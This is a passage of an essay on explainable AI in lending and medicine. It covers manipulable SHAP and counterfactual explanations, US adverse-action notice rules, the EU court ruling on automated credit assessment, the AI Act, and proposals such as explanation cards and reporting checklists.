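The choice of model is probably the hardest for an examiner to challenge. An examiner can object to an unusual method or a strange reference group, but has little reason to object to a random forest that predicts as well as a linear model. The choice still matters to applicants. When Bordt and colleagues trained two credit models with accuracies of 76% and 74%, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first also worked for the second.

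These are ordinary choices that a bank could make in good faith. Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately design explanations to hide what a model relies on.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that such explanations should create trust. People come to trust a human expert by checking the expert's reasons over time, and the expert has an incentive to be honest because a lie could end that trust. But a rejected applicant usually gets one explanation and cannot test it.

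The experiments show that a bank could choose a convenient explanation, but they don't show that banks do so. Bordt and colleagues expect models that are readable by design to be less open to manipulation, though they know of no research that tests this where interests conflict.

Once someone fixes the question that an explanation must answer, there is a correct answer, as with the faithfulness tests. It therefore goes too far to say that nobody can call one reasonable explanation of a complicated model more correct than another. If a law required banks to report how an applicant's score would change if their balance rose to a stated amount, a bank could not choose its answer for a given model, though it could still choose the model.

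### The reasons in a US credit notice

US credit law shows how far a legal rule can narrow these choices. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. According to the regulation's text in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

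The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes an official interpretation of these duties, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. For lenders that use a scoring system, its main points are:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the system actually scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.
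- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

A notice is therefore much like the top few features of an attribution, without the numbers. Under the interpretation, lenders can choose these features in several ways. They can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or just above the passing score, or they can use the average for all applicants. If the scoring system just adds up points for each factor, both methods give interventional SHAP values with the sign reversed, each for a different reference group.

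The two methods can give different reasons. In this invented example, the passing score is 48 and the applicant has 30 points.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the passing score | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| Account balance | 12 | 19 | 15 |
| Length of employment | 8 | 11 | 16 |

If the lender gives two reasons, they are payment history (a shortfall of 8) and account balance (7) under the first method, and payment history (12) and length of employment (8) under the second. The rule limits the lender's discretion but allows both methods, so a lender that would rather not discuss balances could use the second.

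### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Complicated models have no points to compare, so lenders need another method. Shanklin and colleagues examine one that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
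3. Switch the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values in every possible order, and average how much each switch raises the log-odds of default. This is a version of SHAP called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

Shanklin and colleagues ask which of these choices the law's purposes justify. One purpose is to discourage discrimination, since lenders who must state their reasons are less able to act on forbidden ones. Another is to show applicants where they fell short, so they can improve their applications or correct errors.

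The question a notice answers and the notice's educational purpose both support comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualifies. Comparing them with a very strong applicant could identify a factor on which the rejected applicant was already good enough. The bank's procedure allows a reference near the passing score, but the published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. The CFPB's second method, which compares the applicant with all applicants, also fits the educational purpose less well than its first.

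The treatment of interactions is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) raise the log-odds of default by 4 only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
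|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Suppose the bank rejects anyone whose log-odds are more than 6 above the reference profile's, and this applicant's are 9.5 above. Correcting only the late payments lowers the difference to 6.5, and correcting only the inquiries lowers it to 7, so the bank would still reject the applicant in either case. Correcting only utilisation lowers it to 5.5, which is enough for approval. If the utilisation figure is a reporting error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

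Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work. If one bad factor is enough for a penalty and the applicant has two, as in the earlier either-or model, changing either one alone leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor.

B-Shap avoids counting a joint effect twice, which is a good reason to use it if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. But the law doesn't define the term that way, and a notice doesn't report shares. Shanklin and colleagues therefore conclude that the legal setting supports a reference near the passing score but doesn't settle how to treat interactions. A longer notice would reduce the problem. In this example, four reasons would cover every factor, though the applicant still wouldn't know which to correct first.

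### US rules in 2026

In 2022 the CFPB said in a circular that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation still require accurate reasons.

In a larger change, a final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Disparate-impact liability is liability for discrimination when a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not the lender intended it. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

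Outcomes can still create liability under other laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) expects the rule to mainly affect areas such as credit cards, personal loans and car finance, because the Fair Housing Act still covers many mortgages and some state laws also recognise disparate impact. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* says that using a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic still counts as intentional discrimination under ECOA. A former CFPB official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* suggested that courts may reject the rule.

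An auditor who applies the CFPB's rule to a credit card lender now has to show that the lender used a protected characteristic or deliberately chose a proxy for one. A gap in approval rates is no longer enough. The accuracy of the lender's stated reasons therefore matters more, but even an accurate reason may not be enough to show this. For example, a notice that lists the applicant's postcode as a reason doesn't show why the lender decided to use postcodes.

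### What European law requires

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. On 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled on what this means. Its press release, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sets out the main requirements:

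- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how.
- It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.
- A company that claims trade secrets must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

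The Court requires more than the US notice, which need not say how a factor affected the decision. The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible explanation that is unrelated to the model. The Court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. SHAP values don't show this, and a counterfactual shows it for only one set of changes, so running the model on several realistic changes would serve the customer better.

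The Court didn't prescribe a method, so a company can still choose its own. But the ruling on trade secrets means it can't simply refuse to let anyone check that choice.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those that decide on access to loans. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover each system's accuracy and limitations. Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues note in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* that this right covers all the high-risk areas except critical infrastructure.

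Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 mentions SHAP or any other method. Krutský and colleagues report a dispute over whether the Act requires explanation methods at all. Bordt and colleagues, who studied the European Commission's original draft of the Act, thought Article 13 required transparency about how a system works rather than explanations in the computer science sense. This seems the better reading of Article 13. Article 86 does require an explanation, but a deployer might be able to provide one without attributions, for example by stating the rule that led to a rejection.

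The high-risk provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Its official text, European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight. The GDPR duty in the Dun & Bradstreet case already applies, regardless of these dates.

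### Explanations, outcomes and access to the model

Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor can't check whether an explanation relates to the model without running the model on inputs the auditor chooses. An auditor who can do that can test the model's decisions directly and ignore the explanations.

A hypothetical example shows what each kind of evidence contributes. A lender's model approves every applicant from certain postcodes and rejects all others. The model never receives the applicant's group, but 80% of applicants in group A live in those postcodes, compared with 30% in group B.

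| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate explanation of one rejection | The model relied on the postcode | Whether the two groups fare differently |
| Approval rates by group | A gap of 50 percentage points | Which feature produces the gap |
| Running the model on altered applications | Changing only the postcode reverses the decision | Why the lender uses postcodes |
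| Code, training data and internal records | How the lender built the model, and perhaps why it chose postcodes | Motives that nobody wrote down |

If a lender's model used only postcode, SHAP would correctly attribute its decisions entirely to postcode, but wouldn't show whether approval rates differed between groups. Comparing those rates would reveal any gap without an explanation method. This isn't a complete test of fairness, because the groups might differ in how often they repay. Comparing approval rates only among people who would repay would account for this, but the lender can't observe repayment by applicants it rejected.

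An examiner with full access to the code and data can check whether the lender ran its explanation method as described, and can retrain the model with other settings. But Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner would have enough staff to do this for a system built by a large team. They also leave open how many legal questions an examiner can answer just by running the model.

Krutský and colleagues recommend that auditors look for explanations that experts can compare with what they already know. This is risky when interests conflict, because a lender that wants to avoid questions would choose the explanation that experts find plausible. It would be better to use expertise to choose which inputs to alter.

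In *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026) consider audits that a system must pass before it can enter the market, and map which requirements depend on others. On their map, an auditor needs accessible and understandable explanations before judging properties such as fairness, robustness and privacy.

Their own assessment casts doubt on this order. They find that researchers already have measures for most of these properties that don't involve explanations. Little research has explored how an explanation could certify any of the properties except fairness. An auditor can measure a model's error rate or its approval gap without first understanding how the model works.

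The tasks they derive for researchers and regulators are still useful. They want regulators to set minimum requirements, and researchers to establish which explanation methods are relevant to which properties, develop ways to verify the results, and test what auditors understand. An audit report would then give the assumptions, limitations and evidence for each claim. For the lender above, the report could cite tests with altered applications as evidence that the model relies on postcodes and approval rates as evidence that group B fares worse, and list the lender's motive as unproven.

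### Compliance in form and in substance

Bordt and colleagues fear that duties to explain will become a formality. They cite the legal scholars Edwards and Veale, who warn of a "transparency fallacy" in which people receive information that doesn't help them. Some lawful US notices fit this description. An applicant given the reason "length of residence" doesn't learn how long would be enough or whether a longer residence would have changed the decision. Such notices might even do harm if they make an arbitrary decision look objective.

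Shanklin and colleagues are more hopeful because they show that a law's purposes can justify some choices and reveal others that need a defence. Günther and colleagues likewise argue that explanations could help meet some duties under the AI Act if they come with clear statements of what follows from them.

A regulator could settle the choice of explanation method. It could require a reference point near the passing score, prescribe how to treat interactions between features, and make lenders keep the data behind each notice. An examiner with access to the model could then recompute thousands of notices and see whether the stated reasons match. These checks would also weaken the objection that explanations are one-off exchanges, since a lender that regularly gave false reasons would risk discovery. Explanations would then have some value to the examiner as claims the lender has to stand by.

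But such rules wouldn't stop a lender from choosing, among equally accurate models, the one with the most convenient reasons. They also wouldn't reveal a gap between groups, so an examiner who suspects discrimination should still start by comparing outcomes and testing altered applications.

Applicants can't run the model or see how it treats other people, so the argument that access makes explanations redundant doesn't apply to them. An applicant whose credit utilisation was misreported has only the lender's notice as a guide. For that applicant, the most useful notice would name the entries whose correction would have changed the decision, which the lender can find by rerunning its model.

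## Proposals for stating what an explanation supports

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should work out the conditions under which it holds and print them beside it, in a format they call an explanation card. A lender that reruns its model to see which corrections would change a decision can also find these limits. The loan applicant with $4,000 in the bank would then learn that $14,000 is enough, and up to what age that remains true. Other researchers want authors to report how they computed an attribution, or want to test explanations on real tasks. Still others would use models that people can read directly, or keep explanations mainly for developers looking for faults.

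### Cards for counterfactual explanations

To write a card, the provider needs a region in which the counterfactual holds. Günther and colleagues compute it for a decision tree, which sends each applicant through a series of yes-or-no tests to an end point called a leaf. Everyone in a leaf gets the same decision, and the tests leading to the leaf define its limits.

The invented bank that requires $14,000 from applicants under 33 and $20,000 from everyone else uses a small tree of this kind. For the 32-year-old applicant, the calculation has two parts:

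1. The counterfactual lies in the leaf for people under 33 with at least $14,000. The bank approves everyone in that leaf, so the whole leaf is the region in which the counterfactual holds.
2. The applicant's own leaf contains people under 33 with less than $14,000. The provider shifts the approved leaf back by the recommended change of $10,000, so that it starts at $4,000, and takes the overlap of the two. The bank rejects everyone under 33 who has between $4,000 and $14,000, and another $10,000 would get any of them approved.

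The card would therefore state that $14,000 is enough as long as she is under 33. She planned to reapply at 34, so she would learn of the problem before saving for two years.

The advice on one published card, from a decision tree trained on German credit data, is that an applicant without savings should put 100 Deutschmarks in a savings account. The advice holds for any larger sum as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other credits don't affect it, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The card also describes similar applicants who would get the same advice. Another card, for a model that predicts income, recommends a master's degree and working 32 hours a week instead of 25. It also includes an odd condition that the counterfactual alone would not show, which is that the advice holds only if the person's education doesn't go beyond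 a master's.

A card can also show that a counterfactual is nearly useless. If the region covered only balances from $14,000 to $14,050, the applicant would see that she had little chance of keeping her balance within it.

A reader could easily take "valid as long as you are under 33" to mean "invalid from 33", which would be a new false expectation. A leaf is a safe region, but not necessarily the largest one. For example, a 34-year-old with $25,000 is outside the region on the applicant's card but still gets the loan.

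### Cards for SHAP plots

The SHAP card is for a doctor who wants to know whether a dependence plot shows how the prediction would change. The provider builds it in four steps:

1. Find the 50 patients most similar to the one in question, and use the box that encloses them as the region. The card lists its limits, such as ages 29 to 62.
2. Plot these patients' SHAP values against the feature, and fit a line through the dots.
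3. For each patient, vary only this feature and record the model's predictions as a curve. Shift the curve up or down until it passes through that patient's dot.
4. Draw the highest and lowest values of all the shifted curves as dotted lines.

In symbols, the shifted curve for patient i and feature j is

$$c_i(t) = f\bigl(t,\, x_i^{\text{other}}\bigr) - f(x_i) + \Phi_j(x_i)$$

where t is the new value of the feature, the patient's other features stay fixed, and Φⱼ is the SHAP value. In an additive model all the curves coincide, so the band between the dotted lines has no width.

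The band is wide for the invented model described earlier, whose score rises by 3 points from age 43 to 53 without angina and falls by 1 with it. The average SHAP value of age rises clearly, from −1 to +1, but the band runs from −1.75 to 1.25 at age 43 and from −1.25 to 1.75 at age 53. A 43-year-old with angina has a SHAP value of −0.25, so the band allows any change from −1 to +2 by age 53. The doctor can see from the card that the plot doesn't show whether this patient's risk would rise or fall.

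Günther and colleagues drew the band for their real patient whose predicted risk fell with age while the dots rose, and it was wide enough to show the conflict. They intend the card to make such cases visible and don't expect it to fix every SHAP plot.

The card still leaves a lot to the doctor's judgement. Günther and colleagues give no cut-off for when a band is too wide, and a box that spans ages 29 to 62 is a broad definition of similar patients. The band also covers only the patients whose curves the provider drew, so the curve of another patient in the box could fall outside the band. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the SHAP card is more technical than the counterfactual one and hope that others will develop simpler versions.

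### Whether readers use stated limits

Günther and colleagues did not test either card on users. They leave it to future studies to find out whether cards reduce misreadings.

The closest evidence concerns one ingredient, the region. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, showed 252 US adults rejected loan applications. Some participants saw single-point counterfactuals, such as an income of $854, and others saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013. All participants then answered 12 questions, such as whether a new application would succeed. Participants shown ranges answered 9.24 correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for those shown single points, and took no longer.

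Part of this advantage was built in, because a range answers some questions that a single point does not. The result still shows that lay people can use a range when given one. Without a range, many people guessed, and 45 of the 125 who were given single points relied on how close an application was to the counterfactual, although closeness does not guarantee any outcome. People with ranges also felt that they understood more, and in this study people who felt that way tended to score higher.

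These explanations covered only four features and had no paragraphs of caveats. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) argues against listing every limit at the start, because readers would have to work out which ones matter to them. In interviews with nine lay people, the researchers found that extra information didn't reliably correct a misreading. One participant wrongly inferred a feature's importance from a curve that shows how the prediction responds to changes in that feature. When a SHAP chart seemed to support this inference, the participant took it as proof that reading the curve this way was valid.

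Their alternative is a chatbot. When a user asks a question that the current explanation can't answer, the chatbot states why and supplies an explanation that can. In an online study with 316 people, it significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported inferences. This is good evidence that it helps to correct a misreading and answer the question together, but it doesn't show what effect the correction would have alone.

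A chatbot of this kind depends on the user asking questions, and the loan applicant may never think to ask how long the advice will remain valid. A short card listing the one or two limits most likely to affect her, with a way to ask about the rest, would probably serve her better than either proposal alone, but nobody has tested that combination.

### A checklist for reporting attributions

Sarpong and Commey ask less of the provider. Their checklist has ten items that authors should report with any additive attribution, so that another researcher can reproduce the numbers and judge whether they suit the question. They fill it in for a SHAP explanation of a credit model:

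| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted decision trees, probability of default for one record |
| Features | The 14 columns of the dataset |
| Baseline | 1,000 rows from the training data |
| Value function | Interventional |
| Method of calculation | TreeSHAP |
| Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity and three others |
| Approximation error | None, because the calculation is exact |
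| Sanity check | Passed: little similarity to the attributions of a randomised model |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known problems | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

For LIME, the fourth item would describe how the method perturbs the input. The third and fourth items are the most useful to readers, because changing the baseline or the value function can completely change an attribution.

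This model answer still has two gaps. The ninth item requires measures of both stability and faithfulness, but the entry gives only a measure of faithfulness. The calculation is also exact only for the 1,000 rows chosen, and a different 1,000 would give slightly different values. Someone who knows the method can find both gaps by checking the entries, which is a fair argument for the checklist.

The checklist proposed by Sarpong and Commey takes authors little effort, but it helps only readers who know what each entry implies. A doctor who learns that the value function is interventional still doesn't know whether the patient's predicted risk would rise with age. Sarpong and Commey present no evidence that the checklist prevents misreadings.

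### Testing a metric against a task

The checklist of Moshkovitz and colleagues is for research papers that propose or evaluate explanation methods. It asks five questions:

- Does the paper define precisely what it wants to explain, and to whom?
- Could an experiment refute its main claim?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits its stated aim?
- Does it describe a concrete use, beyond a vague claim such as "helps trust"?
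- Does it test the method in its intended setting, with the people who would use it?

The paper on explanation cards does well on the first four criteria and fails the fifth. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that perhaps no single paper meets all five, but they point to earlier work that meets each one separately.

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so they also propose automatic measures that researchers have first validated on a particular task. Suppose the task is to find a hospital tag that an X-ray model relies on. Researchers would give developers explanations from several methods, count how many developers find the tag with each method, and check whether a faithfulness score predicts the count. If it does, later papers could use the score for this task without repeating the whole study. Researchers would also test whether properties such as stability and sparsity help, instead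 of assuming that they do.

The proposal addresses a real weakness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an explanation helps only if it reflects the model accurately and that accuracy carries over to people's understanding. Most faithfulness scores measure only how accurately the explanation reflects the model. For example, in the fraud-review study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, none of the automatic measures could have passed validation.

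A validated score would still apply only to the task and the people in the study. Researchers might also design methods that raise the score without helping anyone, so they would have to repeat the human test from time to time.

### Models that people can read

If a model is its own explanation, there is no need to check whether the explanation is faithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer such models where feasible, but note that many modern models, including language models, have no known readable version.

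The cards are an argument for readable models. Günther and colleagues can easily compute the region around a counterfactual because the model is a decision tree. The invented bank could print its entire rule: applicants under 33 need $14,000 and everyone else needs $20,000. This would tell the applicant what she needs at 34, which isn't on her card. But the tree behind the income card was ten levels deep and could have had up to 1,024 leaves. Few people could read a tree that size, so a card would be a useful summary of it.

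Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, reject the division of models into transparent and black-box. They argue that a model with as few as ten parameters can be hard to analyse, and that the word "transparent" creates the illusion that a model is correct and free of bias.

User studies give them some support. In the 2024 study by Xuan, Small and colleagues, lay people often misread even a complete small model. In preliminary results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people found transparent explanations easier to understand than Shapley values but did better on the comprehension test with Shapley values. Transparent explanations did help people see what they could change, while Shapley values only seemed to help. A readable model is probably the better choice if it is short and about as accurate as the alternative. A developer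 can compare their accuracy by training both. Users may still need help reading the model, and they can mistake its rules for causes in the real world.

### Explanations that raise questions

Biecek and Samek want developers to use explanations mainly to question models. They distinguish research that helps users trust or contest a decision from research that helps developers explore and debug a model, and argue that the second kind has received too little attention.

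An explanation doesn't need to be as reliable when a developer uses it only to decide what to test. When LIME listed "Posting" as evidence about religion, a developer could test the model without the message headers. The evidence would then come from the test, so a misleading explanation would have wasted only some time. This approach is weaker at finding faults that the explanation doesn't show, because a normal-looking saliency map gives a developer no reason to run a test.

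Biecek and Samek recommend combining several kinds of explanation to reduce that risk. But the lay people Xuan and colleagues interviewed often used a second explanation to confirm what they already believed. Developers may be more critical, but they too should decide in advance which result would count against their first interpretation.

Biecek and Samek also deny that a user study is the ultimate test of a method. They reasonably point out that novices can't judge a tool for expert radiologists, and that bank customers needn't understand a tool that only developers will see. They would judge a method by whether it measurably benefits its intended users, which is close to what Moshkovitz and colleagues want. The two papers differ more over priorities. Biecek and Samek think developers urgently need more methods, while Moshkovitz and colleagues think researchers have already developed new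 methods faster than ways to judge them. Moshkovitz and colleagues' view seems more convincing, because so many methods haven't been tested on any task.

Neither view does much for a rejected applicant, who needs an answer that she can act on. A card comes closer to providing one.

### Computation, length and honesty

A SHAP card with 13 features, 50 patients and 20 values per feature requires 13,000 predictions, which take little compute for a small model. Finding regions for counterfactuals can be harder. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, one method for random forests becomes impractical at ordinary sizes, and its faster version doesn't guarantee that every point in the region gets the better decision. They used a newer method, FACET, which gives this guarantee at a reasonable speed. For other models, a provider can propose a region and test random points inside it. If 1,000 points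 all pass, the provider can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the region fails, but this doesn't prove that every point passes.

Longer cards also take longer to read. In the study by VanNostrand and colleagues, people who saw counterfactuals as text took 8.2 minutes to answer the questions, while those who saw charts took 6.0, with no clear difference in understanding. Explanation cards for counterfactuals are all text, so a chart of the permitted ranges might work better. A bonus payment also gave people in that study a reason to read carefully, so people might read an actual card less carefully.

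The most serious drawback is that the reader has to trust the provider. Without access to the model, an applicant can't check the region on her card, and a bank could exaggerate it or choose whichever counterfactual produces the most convenient card. The claim on the card is at least precise enough for someone else to refute. An examiner with access to the model could test random points inside the region, and a single rejection would prove the claim wrong.

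An accurate card can also go out of date, because the guarantee covers one fixed model and the bank may well retrain its model while the applicant is saving. A counterfactual for the old model may then be wrong for the new one. The published cards give advice for a later application without stating how long the model will stay in use. A bank could fix this by printing an expiry date on each card and honouring the card until then, even if it changes the model.
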